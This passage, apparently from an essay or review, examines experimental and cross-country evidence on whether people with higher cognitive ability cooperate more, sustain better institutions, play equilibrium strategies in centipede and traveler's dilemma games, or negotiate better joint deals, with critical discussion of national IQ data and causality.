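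High scorers were no more likely than others to cooperate in the first round. But when both players did cooperate in that round, higher scorers were more likely to cooperate again in the second, by 11 to 28 percentage points per standard deviation in test score, depending on the method. These estimates come from only 51 choices, and the larger one from only 25. Still, the Warwick groups also started with similar levels of cooperation and then diverged. The higher score in a pair predicted cooperation about as well as the pair's average did, and somewhat better than the lower score. This fits the mixed sessions at Heidelberg, where low scorers learned to cooperate from higher-scoring partners.

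The same students also played a ten-round stag hunt, in which nobody gains by abandoning the efficient outcome. Neither individual scores nor pair averages predicted success in this game, which matches the Warwick result. More patient pairs did better in the stag hunt, but patience had no clear relationship with overall cooperation in the dilemma.

Earlier studies of pairs disagree about how strongly IQ is linked to cooperation. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe an experiment by Segal and Hershberger (1999) in which twins knowingly played 100 rounds against each other. Pairs with higher average IQs cooperated together more often (a correlation of 0.31) and defected together less often (−0.27). IQ therefore accounted for about 10% of the variation between pairs in how often they cooperated together. Twins share a home and expect to know each other for life, so the result may not apply to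 strangers. In an older experiment by Terhune (1974), with 150 rounds, the correlation was only 0.1 and was not statistically significant. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that practice may outweigh the effect of intelligence in long games. But the twins also played a long game, and at Warwick the gap widened with practice.

To avoid the unmeasured differences between high and low scorers, some experimenters have temporarily reduced players' capacity to think. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), whose work Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also summarize, had some players play a memory game between rounds. Those players remembered earlier moves less well and less often used win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that requires keeping track of both sides' moves. Players who used it cooperated more and earned more.

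Duffy and Smith (2012) had groups of four play a repeated dilemma while memorizing either a two-digit or a seven-digit number. The groups with the easier number cooperated slightly more in early rounds, although the evidence is weak. They then shifted to defection faster over the last five rounds. Spare mental capacity apparently helped players build up cooperation and notice when it was about to stop benefiting them.

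### From pairs to nations

*National IQ and National Productivity* (Jones, 2011) argues that average IQ matters far more for a country's productivity than individual IQ does for a person's earnings. Within a country, someone who scores 15 IQ points higher earns about 15% more, perhaps less (13% in rural Pakistan). Across countries, a 15-point difference in average IQ goes with a 150% difference in productivity. Jones attributes the gap to what he calls the "hive mind", in which most of the benefit of a person's intelligence goes to other people.

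Jones proposes several channels. Intelligent people save more and tend to support market-friendly policies. They may also make possible delicate kinds of production that one careless worker can ruin. The channel relevant here is cooperation. He argues that the institutions that create wealth depend on trust and trustworthiness, so a population that is better at sustaining cooperation should have better institutions and less rent-seeking (effort spent on capturing wealth instead of creating it).

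One experiment connects test scores to rule-making fairly directly. Louis Putterman and his colleagues had students at Brown University contribute money to a common pot that grew and was then shared out. As Jones describes it, students with higher IQs put in more during the early rounds. When the group could vote on penalties, these students were also more likely to vote for a rule that punished people who contributed little. Ability could improve institutions in this way, at least among a few students who all understood the game.

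The spillover in the George Mason experiment was much smaller than the gap Jones wants to explain. A rise in both players' scores benefited each player about twice as much as a rise in their own score alone, while the national figure is ten times the individual one. People in a country have many more partners and much more time than players in a ten-round game, so the spillover could well be larger. But nobody has measured a tenfold spillover, and part of the gap could exist because national wealth raises test scores.

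Jones also points out that the average wages of immigrants to the United States from different Asian and Pacific countries differ by only 20–30%. This supports his view that most of the productivity gap has causes outside the individual worker, but it equally supports any other theory in which the place matters more than the person, whether because of its laws, machinery or history.

### Corruption and property rights

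If the cooperation channel works, countries with higher scores should have better institutions. Potrafke tested this with 125 countries in *Intelligence and Corruption* (2011; published in *Economics Letters* in 2012). He measured corruption with Transparency International's 2010 index, reversed so that it runs from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme), and took IQ figures from databases that Richard Lynn and his co-authors had compiled from published studies. Countries with higher IQ scores tended to have less corruption, with a correlation of −0.63.

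Potrafke describes a strong effect, in which a rise of one standard deviation in national IQ (about 12 points) goes with a fall of about 1.2 points in corruption. That estimate ignores income, and it shrinks to about 0.6 points when he adjusts for income, democracy, economic globalization, continent and the origin of each country's legal system. Adding years of schooling barely changes the estimate but makes it less certain, so that it is significant at the 5% level with only one of the three IQ databases he tried.

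He argues that corruption is a prisoner's dilemma and that intelligent people, who have longer time horizons, take the later harm from corruption into account. But a bribe is also an agreement from which both the official and the person who pays gain. No court will enforce it, so each has to trust the other to deliver. People who are good at keeping unwritten bargains might be good at keeping this one too. Low corruption is therefore only indirect evidence that a country's people reach efficient agreements.

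Jones and Potrafke (2013), in *Human Capital and National Institutional Quality*, studied property rights instead of corruption. They used a 1-to-10 index from the Property Rights Alliance, an affiliate of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform. They also tried a second source of test scores, based on the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and rescaled to resemble IQ. The table gives the difference in the index associated with a 10-point difference in scores. Estimates in parentheses are not significant at the 5% level.

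| Scores | Adjusted for continent | Also for legal origin and income | Also for years of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| National IQ, 2002 data | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| National IQ, 2006 data | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| National IQ, 2010 data | 0.83 | 0.30 | (0.22) |
| School tests, national average | 0.78 | 0.23 | (0.18) |
| School tests, 95th percentile | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| School tests, 5th percentile | 0.59 | (0.15) | (0.12) |

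The samples range from 81 to 113 countries in the first column and from 74 to 103 in the last. Every estimate falls by more than half when Jones and Potrafke adjust for legal origin and income, and the most recent IQ data give the weakest of the three IQ results. Years of schooling rarely predict the index once test scores are included, so what students have learned seems to matter more than how long they attended school.

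The result partly holds when school test scores replace IQ. After all the adjustments, the national average no longer clearly predicts property rights, but the 95th percentile score, which separates the top 5% of students from the rest, still does. The finished working paper, *Human Capital and National Institutional Quality* (2014), identifies average IQ and the 95th percentile score as the robust predictors. This could mean that a small, able group of lawyers and officials matters more than the typical citizen. The George Mason pairs showed a similar pattern, with the higher score in each pair predicting cooperation better than the lower one.

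However, the link at the 95th percentile comes mainly from one part of the index, the protection of intellectual property. After all the adjustments, none of the school-test measures is a significant predictor of the part that covers corruption and political stability. This fits poorly with the cooperation channel, because resisting corruption seems much more like keeping a truce than protecting patents does. The link may instead exist because countries with many excellent students have more inventions to protect.

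### How good are the national scores?

The best-known criticism of the IQ data concerns sub-Saharan Africa. Wicherts and colleagues (2010) argued that Lynn and his co-authors had relied on unrepresentative samples and set African averages too low. Their review of tests on healthy people of normal social standing put the average at about 80. Jones and Potrafke reply that this may be an overestimate because the review focused on healthy people who weren't poor, but they accept that the higher figures could well be better. Sear (2022) also objects to the unrepresentative samples behind national IQ figures.

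They also repeated their analysis after raising every sub-Saharan score below 76 to 76, and again with a minimum of 80, and the results hardly changed. When Potrafke did this for corruption, the estimated effect per IQ point went up. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because narrowing the range of scores makes each point correspond to a larger difference in corruption. But IQ alone also accounted for slightly more of the variation in corruption (46% with a minimum of 80, up from 40%), so differences among the lowest scores seem to have been mostly noise.

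Raising low scores corrects only one kind of error. Lynn and his co-authors had no test results for many countries in the 2002 and 2006 databases, or for 18 of the 108 in the 2010 one, so they estimated those scores from neighboring countries. Neighbors often have similar governments as well as similar schools, so an estimated score can appear to predict a country's institutions.

It is also hard to know whether scores from different countries are comparable. Jones describes a study of arsenic in well water in which researchers tested children in Bangladesh. They dropped the parts of a standard IQ test that seemed unsuitable and replaced "apple" with "mango" and "piano" with "flute". They were still reluctant to express the results as IQ points, because no Bangladeshi norms existed. In defense of the data, Jones and Potrafke cite a correlation of 0.92 between the 2010 IQ figures and scores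 on international school tests. This is reassuring for countries that take part in the school tests, but it isn't evidence about the others, many of which are poor and have little other data.

### Which causes which?

Better test data would not settle whether intelligence improves institutions, because good institutions may also raise test scores. Jones and Potrafke accept this possibility, since good institutions bring prosperity, health and better schools. *Institutional Quality Mediates the Effect of Human Capital on Economic Performance* treats effective government as one of the inputs that determine how much a country's students learn.

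A government capable of cleaning the water and feeding children properly would tend to have higher-scoring citizens, even if higher scores did not improve government. Jones himself supplies some of the best evidence for this, though he offers it as grounds for optimism about poor countries. He argues that national IQ can be raised, and cites studies linking lower scores to lead, arsenic and fluoride. In one Indian experiment, ten weeks of zinc supplements increased children's correct answers on the Raven's test by 15–25%. IQ scores in developed countries have also risen by two or three points a decade, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

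Adjusting for income doesn't remove this problem. Of two equally rich countries, the better-governed one may still have cleaner water and better schools, and so higher scores. Jones and Potrafke point out that the adjustment can also make the estimate too low. If intelligence makes a country richer, and wealth then improves its institutions, holding income constant hides part of the real effect. The adjusted estimates could therefore be too high or too low, and comparing countries at a single moment can't show which. *Quality of Institutions (2012)*, a similar study that also found a positive link, warns against concluding that some countries have better institutions because their populations are more intelligent.

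In a study of 94 countries, summarized in the University of Marburg's *New Publication in Empirical Economics* (2019), Mohammad Reza Farzanegan found that higher cognitive ability went with lower corruption only in countries whose legal systems were already relatively good. This resembles the experiment with the grim-trigger robot, in which able players were more likely than others to cooperate when cooperation benefited them and to defect when it didn't. An official who thinks far ahead has much more reason to refuse a bribe if the courts are likely to catch him. If this explains the result, intelligence may help good institutions work without having created them.

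## When does better strategic reasoning leave both sides poorer?

In the games played at Warwick and Heidelberg, steady cooperation was an equilibrium, so players who thought ahead had a selfish reason to keep cooperating. Other games offer no such reason because their only equilibrium leaves both players poor. Two players who never work out that equilibrium can earn far more than two who play it. If more intelligent agents always played the equilibrium, both forms of the claim would fail in these games. Economists have therefore tested the games on people who ought to be most likely to play it, including chess grandmasters and professional game theorists.

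### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total doubles each time someone continues, and whoever stops gets the larger part of it. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, used these payoffs, in dollars:

| Decision | Who decides | Ana gets if the game stops here | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 4 | 1 | 5 |
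| 2 | Ben | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | Ana | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | Ben | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| 5 | Ana | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | Ben | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Nobody stops | | 256 | 64 | 320 |

Backward induction starts from the last decision. At decision 6, Ben gets $128 by stopping and $64 by continuing, so he stops. Ana expects this at decision 5, so she stops to get $64 instead of $32. Ben expects that at decision 4 and stops to get $32 instead of $16. By the same reasoning, Ana stops at decision 3 ($16 against $8) and Ben at decision 2 ($8 against $4). At decision 1, Ana therefore takes her $4, because continuing would bring her only $2. Together they get $5 out of a possible $320. Both would do far better if Ben could commit to continuing, but the rules don't allow it.

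Most people don't play like this. Caltech reports that in an early experiment with a four-move version, only one of 138 participants took the money at every opportunity, and nine passed even on the fourth turn.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij ran the game at chess tournaments in Spain because working backwards from an ending is a large part of playing chess well. The first player stopped at once in 69% of the pairs. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) reanalyzes data from 211 pairs and finds that 73% of Federation Masters, 76% of the higher-ranked International Masters, and all 26 grandmasters stopped at once when they moved first. Students did so 7.5% of the time. Across the three titles, pairs in which a titled player moved first earned an average of about $6.

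The second part of the study put students and chess players in a laboratory, where each person played ten games. When students played each other, 3% of games ended at once, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013). When students played chess players, this was ten times as common. Facing a chess player changed what the students expected from their opponents, either because they knew whom they were facing or because they learned from the first few games. It can't have made them better at backward induction. When Heidelberg and Frankfurt students saw each other's test scores, the high scorers trusted low scorers less. Here the less skilled players seem to have distrusted the experts, but the pairs lost money in both cases.

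### The same game at other tournaments

In *Checkmate* (2009, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), Levitt, List and Sadoff repeated the tournament experiment with the same payoffs and 206 chess players near Chicago and in Philadelphia, and got nearly the opposite result. The first player stopped at once in only 4 of 102 pairs, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did so. Nearly half the games reached decision 5. The average pair earned about $76, 15 times the equilibrium total but less than a quarter of the $320.

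Of the 19 players who reached decision 6, seven continued, giving up $64 so that a stranger could have $256. A player doesn't need backward induction to see that loss. One grandmaster whose game went to the end explained his choice by saying of his unseen opponent, "But this man is my friend. I can trust him."

Levitt and colleagues also tested whether their players could reason backwards in a game where trust plays no part. In Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must then leave a total from 91 to 99. The same holds for 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so whoever moves second can always win. In 57% of pairs, one player took the total to 10 and made no mistake afterwards. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals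 became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved the game at the first move. So even among chess players, backward induction in an unfamiliar game depends on how easy the pattern is to spot.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of Race to 100. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none of the ten stopped at once. The fifteen stopped at about 16% of all the decisions they faced, while the 87 players who showed no skill at Race to 100 stopped at about 15%. Players of middling skill stopped about twice as often as either group. Levitt and colleagues conclude that skill at backward induction doesn't predict stopping. Only four people stopped at decision 1, so no measure of skill could have predicted much there. But the flawless players show that someone can be able to find the equilibrium and still choose not to play it.

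It isn't clear why the two tournament experiments disagree. All 26 grandmasters in one stopped at once, while none of the 16 in the other did. Neither chance nor a difference in chess strength can explain this. Levitt and colleagues copied the Spanish design as closely as they could, with anonymous partners who played the centipede game once. Their pairs also played Race to 100 together, but the players didn't know that more games would follow, and pairs who began with the centipede game stopped at once even less often (1.9%).

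A more promising difference is that the American players weren't told that their partner was a chess player, but most of them probably guessed, since they were in the hotel hosting the tournament. Levitt and colleagues also suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for instance by agreeing on a draw or on how to split the prize money. Their evidence is anecdotal, and it doesn't explain why players in Spain would be different.

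Expert reasoners destroyed the surplus in the Spanish study and preserved it in the American one, so neither result can support a general rule about what they do in this game.

### What each player expects of the other

Suppose Ana is selfish and plans to continue now and stop on her next turn. She gets $2 if Ben stops straight away and $16 if he continues. If *q* is the chance that he continues, her expected payoff in dollars is 2 + 14*q*, which is more than the $4 she gets by stopping now whenever *q* is above 1/7. Because the payoffs keep doubling, the same threshold applies at every decision except the last.

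So even if Ana can work out the equilibrium, she has reason to stop only if she is at least six-sevenths sure that Ben will stop at his next turn. Ben's choice depends on what he expects her to do. In the American games, 90% of second players continued at their first opportunity. First players who continued ended up with $44.85 on average, so a selfish first player would have earned much less by stopping at once.

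Even in Spain, stopping immediately may not have earned first players more than continuing. Eleven of the International and Federation Masters continued at decision 1. In eight of those games the second player stopped immediately, and the other three ended at decision 3, so the eleven averaged $5.82, compared with the $4 they had turned down. Eleven games are far too few to be conclusive, but they show that stopping first, the equilibrium choice, is more profitable only when the opponent is very likely to stop at the next decision.

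A few generous players can make it rational for selfish ones to continue. If Ana thinks Ben might always continue, she gains by letting the total grow for a while. A selfish Ben can then gain by continuing too, because Ana can't tell him from a generous player. In models of this kind, players become more likely to stop as the total grows. The American chess players did too, with the share who stopped rising from 4% at decision 1 to 35% at decision 4 and 63% at decision 6.

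Neither tournament experiment asked players what they expected. *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) did, using 120 students in Pittsburgh and a version with three decisions. Most choices were the best reply to the player's own forecast (the rate was not significantly below 80%). But players often doubted that their partner was choosing rationally, more so than players in a second version where the total payoff was the same whenever the game stopped. Over 15 rounds, players who moved second became steadily more confident that first movers were rational when the total was fixed, but not when it grew. Many players who depart from the equilibrium therefore seem to reason well but doubt that their partners do.

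Philosophers and game theorists still disagree about whether perfectly rational players would stop. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (Broome and Rabinowicz, 1999) defends the argument as valid and concludes that the game will end at the first move. Levitt and colleagues cite the game theorist Philip Reny, who points out that once Ana has continued, Ben can't still believe that both players are rational and expect each other to be. Ben then has no firm basis for predicting what she will do next, and if Ana foresees his uncertainty, continuing may be rational after all. The disagreement matters for the limit form of the claim because, if Broome and Rabinowicz are right, two selfish and perfectly rational players who are certain of each other's rationality would end up with $5.

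### The traveler's dilemma

In 1994, the economist Kaushik Basu devised a similar puzzle, in which the players move at the same time. As he describes it in his Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travelers and asks each to claim a value from $2 to $100. If the claims match, the airline pays both that amount. If they differ, it pays both the lower claim, plus $2 for whoever claimed less and minus $2 for whoever claimed more.

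Suppose Ana and Ben both plan to claim $100. Ana can get $101 by claiming $99 instead. If Ben anticipates this and also claims $99, her best claim is $98, which pays her $100. Each further step of reasoning lowers the best claim by a dollar, until both claim and receive $2. Neither can go lower, and a player who raises the claim alone gets nothing. The only equilibrium therefore pays the pair $4, whereas two claims of $100 would have paid them $200.

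If the travelers could claim only 2 or 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a selfish player would claim 2 whatever the other did. In the full game, claiming 2 is best only if the other traveler claims 2 or 3. As in the centipede game, a player who has worked out the equilibrium still has to guess whether the other will play it.

Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, gave the game to people who could certainly solve it. Fifty-one members of the Game Theory Society each entered a strategy to play against all the others, and one entrant, drawn at random, would win $20 times their average payoff. Of the 45 who entered a single number, three chose 2, 23 chose a number from 95 to 99, and ten chose 100. The entrant drawn had averaged $85 a game and collected $1,700. According to *Real-life strategies*, a web summary of the experiment, a claim of 97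 would have earned the most, and a claim of 2, which could never bring in more than $4 a game, earned the least.

Becker and colleagues also asked the entrants what they expected the others to do, and very few expected the equilibrium, which was sensible. Suppose a share *s* of players claim 100 and the rest claim 2. Claiming 99 then earns 101 against a player in the first group and nothing against one in the second, while claiming 2 earns 4 and 2 respectively. Claiming 99 therefore earns more on average when *s* is above 2/99, or about 2%. About a fifth of the game theorists claimed 100.

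Those who claimed 100 are harder to explain, because a claim of 99 never earns less and sometimes earns more. Perhaps they wanted both players to do well, or perhaps they didn't care about an extra dollar when only one entrant in 51 got paid. Their claims made it profitable for everyone else to claim high amounts. Becker and colleagues build a model in which some players always claim 100, some always claim the minimum, and the rest are selfish and reason correctly. The selfish players claim between 94 and 99, but if nobody claimed 100, all the model's players would end up claiming 2. The high earnings therefore depend on players believing that someone in the group will act against their own interest, and a group of selfish experts who knew each other well might stop believing this.

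Basu still doubts that they would end up at 2. He says he would claim about 95, expecting a similar number from the other player, and that both would do well by ignoring the argument for going one lower. But he concedes that he can't make this idea precise. If ruthless players are known to choose from 90 to 99, then 98 is always at least as good as 99, and once 99 is ruled out, the undercutting starts again.

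### The size of the penalty

Raising the bonus and penalty doesn't change the equilibrium, but it greatly changes what people do. In an experiment by Monica Capra and her colleagues, which Basu describes, economics students made claims from 80 to 200 cents. The average claim was 180 with a penalty of 5 cents and 120 with a penalty of 80 cents. When the students played repeatedly, claims fell towards the equilibrium of 80 if the penalty was large but rose towards 200 if it was small.

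The calculation used for the game theorists gives a plausible reason. If some students claim 200 and the rest claim 80, a selfish student with a 5-cent penalty should make a high claim once about 4% of the others claim 200. With an 80-cent penalty, that share has to be about 40%. When the penalty is small, a student risks little money by betting on the other player's generosity or carelessness. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied the two players' penalties separately and found that changing a player's own bonus and penalty was enough to explain the whole effect. This suggests that people lower their claims mainly because of what a high claim might cost them.

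The effect can be even stronger when people play only once. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* describes a game with claims between 180 and 300, in which about 80% of players claimed 290 or more when the penalty was small and about 80% claimed exactly 180 when it was large. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions*, found the same kind of reversal in a range of games that people played once. In each game, behavior matched the equilibrium under one set of payoffs but departed far from it when the payoffs changed. A result from a single set of payoffs, such as the game theorists' claims with a $2 penalty, is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would play for higher stakes.

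None of these studies compares better and worse reasoners in the same game. Baader and Vostroknutov (2017), in *Interaction of Reasoning Ability and Distributional Preferences in a Social Dilemma*, made that comparison with 118 students in Maastricht, who made claims from 10 to 100 tokens with a bonus and penalty of 10. To measure backward induction separately, they had the students play ten rounds of a shorter race, to 15. Among economics students, those who made more mistakes in the race were about 25 percentage points less likely to claim the full 100. Among other students, mistakes made no clear difference. Students who preferred to help the worst-off person when dividing money among three people were more likely to claim 100.

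If careful reasoning led people to the equilibrium, the better reasoners should have claimed less. The economics students who claimed less than others seem to have followed the undercutting argument, or played safe, without noticing how many people would claim 100. We should not make too much of this, because economics students made fewer mistakes in the race than the others (15% against 21%) but claimed 100 less often (31% against 51%). Among those who claimed less than 100, however, economics students claimed more on average (60 tokens against 43).

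### Dilemmas played once

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, hopeful expectations give a selfish player no reason to cooperate, so better reasoning might do straightforward harm.

An experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain found some evidence that better reasoning can leave both sides poorer. The researchers sorted 162 students into four groups by whether they scored high or low on a test of abstract reasoning and whether they gave more or less than others when dividing €10 with a stranger. Within each group, the students first played ten single-round dilemmas against changing partners. More generous students cooperated more, and better reasoners cooperated less. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so students high on both measures cooperated about as often as students low on both.

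The better reasoners also predicted their partners' choices more accurately in the first four single dilemmas. Students cooperated while expecting their partner to defect in under 3% of choices, so even the generous ones cooperated because they hoped for cooperation in return. Students with lower reasoning scores overestimated how often their partners would cooperate.

The students then played three repeated dilemmas, each lasting ten rounds with the same partner. In the first, students with higher reasoning scores cooperated more. The researchers describe reasoning as reinforcing altruism here, but altruism had no measurable effect of its own in the repeated games. The effect of reasoning is also fragile, since it appears in an analysis of exact scores but not in a comparison of the four groups. In the second and third repeated games, neither trait made a clear difference. Both partners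 cooperated in around 60% of rounds in the third game, until cooperation collapsed at the end. Players following backward induction would have defected from round one, but the better reasoners showed no sign of defecting sooner than anyone else.

Lohse (2014), in *Smart or Selfish*, found the opposite pattern in a different one-shot game. Heidelberg students in groups of four each received 20 tokens. A student earned 20 cents for each token kept, while each token contributed paid all four members 10 cents. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 10 cents and raised the group's total earnings by 20 cents. Students who got none of the three Cognitive Reflection Test questions right contributed 44% of their tokens, and students who got all three right contributed 73%. The group's gain is proportional to its contributions, so a group made up entirely of students who scored zero would capture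 44% of the available surplus, and a group of students who scored three would capture 73%.

Misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain why high scorers contributed. When Lohse replaced the other three members with a computer program that gained nothing from contributions, the top scorers gave only about a quarter of their tokens, while the lowest scorers gave 36%. Lohse also asked students afterwards which contribution would have earned them the most. Only 55% correctly answered zero, but even among these students, higher scorers contributed more, and the link was slightly stronger than among all students.

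With only seven seconds to decide, high scorers gave less and the link disappeared. Lohse speculates that able people may be more patient, have better self-control, or feel they can afford to be generous because they expect to earn more later. Perhaps some also treat a one-off game as part of an ongoing relationship.

Other studies found the opposite. Lohse cites an experiment by Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine in which more intelligent people defected more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and another in which people who never contributed to a public good scored higher on the same reflection test than people who did. The studies differ in too many ways, including their tests, payoffs and participants, to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. The evidence doesn't show whether more intelligent people create more or less surplus when the parties will never meet again and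 can't sign a contract.

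## Do people with higher mental ability negotiate better joint deals?

### The recruiter and the candidate

Negotiation experiments test whether people can find an efficient deal, not whether they stick to an obvious one. Participants can sign a binding agreement, but each knows only what the terms are worth to themselves.

The New Recruit exercise is a widely used task in which a recruiter and a job candidate settle eight issues, such as salary, vacation days and moving expenses. Each issue has five possible settlements, and each side has a private sheet listing the points it earns for each one. *Sense and sensibility* (Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues, 2017) used a version in which two issues are purely distributive, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. On two others, both sides want the same thing, though neither can see the other's sheet. Each of the remaining four matters more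 to one side than to the other, so the two can trade, as when Ana took issue X and Ben took issue Y.

In this version, the two negotiators can score at most 13,200 points combined. One of them can score that much only if the other scores zero or less. A high individual score may therefore reflect a good joint deal or a weak opponent.

Schlegel and colleagues report a correlation of −0.77 between the two sides' points. The correlation would be −1 if the total never varied. Each person's score is half the total, plus or minus half the gap between the two scores. If scores vary equally in both roles, the total accounts for (1 − 0.77)/2, or about 12%, of the variation in individual scores, and the split accounts for the other 88%. A study of individual scores alone would therefore mostly measure who got the larger share.

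### A price and a shopping mall

In *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, Barry and Friedman (1998) studied the role of mental ability in both kinds of bargaining. They measured the ability of graduate management students by their scores on the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools.

In the distributive study, 184 pairs negotiated the unit price of an industrial commodity. The seller could accept $10 or more and the buyer could pay up to $35, so every deal in that range created $25 per unit and the price only divided it. Students with higher GMAT scores did not get significantly better prices. Students' gains were much more closely related to the prices they said they had aimed for, with a correlation of almost 0.6, although they reported those targets only afterwards. Only the four pairs who failed to agree lost any surplus, so this study provides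 little evidence about efficiency.

In the integrative study, 49 pairs of students negotiated a clause in a shopping mall contract that governed how freely a large store could change the use of its space or sublet it. They had no list of options, so they had to invent the terms and write them down. Two doctoral students then rated the 43 signed agreements from 1 to 7 on their value to the developer, their value to the store, and how fully they served both sides' interests.

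Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that ability accounts for. The price results use each student's own score, and the mall results use the pair's combined score.

| Outcome | Correlation with ability | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Price: buyer's gain | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| Price: seller's gain | 0.02 | 0.04% |
| Mall: combined value to both sides | 0.40 | 16% |
| Mall: how fully the deal served both sides' interests | 0.50 | 25% |

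The mall correlations are surprisingly large compared with the correlation between ability and job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pools 153 samples with 40,740 people and finds a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after statistical corrections, which is 3–5% of the variance. Barry and Friedman's estimate of 0.40 comes from only 38 pairs with complete data, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

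The ratings are also an imperfect measure of surplus. The raters had to spread the agreements along a bell curve, so the ratings show which deals were better but not how much better. The raters judged written contracts, so more able students may have scored higher simply because they wrote more clearly. These results also exclude the six pairs who reached an impasse.

Negotiators with higher ability did not get better outcomes for themselves. The developer's GMAT score had a correlation of 0.50 with the deal's value to the store and −0.26 with its value to the developer, though the second figure is not clearly different from zero. The store negotiator's score predicted neither side's outcome. Barry and Friedman suggest that the smarter negotiator understood what the other side needed and could provide it while giving up little, but could not get more in return. The partner may have received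 all the benefit of a negotiator's high score here, compared with roughly half, it seemed, in the repeated dilemma at George Mason.

Barry and Friedman also compared pairs by whether each member scored above or below the median. Combined value averaged 8.94 when both scored high, 7.97 in mixed pairs and 7.50 when both scored low. They conclude that one able negotiator can improve a deal and that a second improves it further. The evidence for the first claim is weaker, because mixed pairs did not do significantly better than low-scoring pairs. Unlike in Heidelberg, there is no sign that mixing raises the total, since the mixed pairs' average was below 8.22, the midpoint of the averages for high and low pairs. But with only eight high-scoring pairs, that comparison is very uncertain.

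### The old consensus

For decades, most negotiation researchers thought that individual differences hardly mattered. The early evidence was mixed. Barry and Friedman describe a 1975 review that covered 16 experiments on authoritarian personality and bargaining. Nine found a link and seven didn't.

In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) report a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and numerous personality traits all predicted negotiation outcomes. They call the earlier consensus that such differences are irrelevant misguided, and trace it to an early narrative review based on limited data.

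This establishes that individual differences matter, but the effect of mental ability may be small. Schlegel and colleagues list four earlier studies of ability and joint gains, including Barry and Friedman's. All four found a positive link, but Schlegel and colleagues describe the effects as small. *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, also concludes that intelligence and creativity help people reach win-win agreements. But it identifies positive expectations and comfort with negotiating as the strongest and most reliable predictors of performance.

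Sharma and colleagues found stronger effects in field data than in the laboratory. This would support the average form of the claim if the field studies measured joint gains, but negotiations outside the laboratory have no points sheets from which to calculate them. Sharma (2015) observed in his dissertation, *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation*, that no valid and reliable rating of negotiation effectiveness existed, and he tried to develop one. Such a rating might reflect how much people win for their employers, or how clever they seem, rather than how much value their agreements create.

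### A test of reasoning and emotion

Schlegel and colleagues gave the New Recruit exercise to 65 pairs in Switzerland, mostly students, and paid them according to their points. The participants also took a 20-minute reasoning test with numbers, shapes and words. Neither the recruiter's nor the candidate's test score predicted joint gains, and higher scorers didn't earn more for themselves.

Skill at recognizing emotions did predict joint gains. To test this skill, people watched 83 short clips of actors and chose which of 14 emotions each actor was expressing. When the recruiter did well on this test, the pair reached higher joint gains and the candidate earned more. The candidate's own skill had no clear effect on joint gains. Pairs also reached higher joint gains when the recruiter scored higher on a test of emotional understanding, which covers how emotions relate to situations. Schlegel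 and colleagues suggest that the recruiter's skills matter more because recruiters tend to lead the discussion.

An earlier experiment, *Reading your Counterpart*, also linked emotion recognition to joint gains. Participants from Singapore who played the seller created more value if they were better at recognizing facial expressions, but they also claimed a greater share of it. The two studies' results therefore differ on who benefits.

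Both effects also appeared in only one role. Schlegel and colleagues analyzed joint gains separately for each of seven test scores and estimated six effects each time, so about two of the 42 estimates would look significant by chance. It is too early to conclude that recognizing emotions helps more than reasoning does.

### Why the results differ

The Swiss study was too small to rule out a modest effect of mental ability. By its own power analysis, it was somewhat too small to detect standardized effects below 0.25. It had even less power for joint gains, because its 130 participants formed only 65 pairs, and the main analysis left out one pair that failed to agree. With 64 pairs, a simple test would detect a true correlation of 0.40 about nine times in ten, but a correlation of 0.20 only about one time in three. The actual analysis was less sensitive because it estimated separate effects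 for recruiters and candidates. The results are therefore some evidence against an effect as large as Barry and Friedman's, but a true correlation between about 0.1 and 0.3 would fit both studies. Ability would then account for 1–9% of the variation in joint gains.

Student samples can also hide an effect by including too narrow a range of ability. If a sample has half the spread of the wider population, a true correlation of 0.20 shrinks to about 0.10. Schlegel and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because reasoning scores varied more than emotion scores in their sample. That comparison is weak evidence, since the spread of scores depends partly on how hard each test is. Even so, a narrow range can't easily explain why the two studies disagree, because Barry and Friedman's students were also highly selected and showed the larger effect. They averaged about 600 on an exam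 with an overall average of about 500.

The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Students in the mall negotiation had to invent solutions and work out what each would be worth, whereas the New Recruit exercise gives negotiators the options and their values. Jang, Bottom and Elfenbein (2025), in *From Preparation to Performance*, suspected that such structured tasks had hidden the effect of another trait, conscientiousness. When they used a complex simulation that required a lot of planning, conscientious people planned more and claimed more value.

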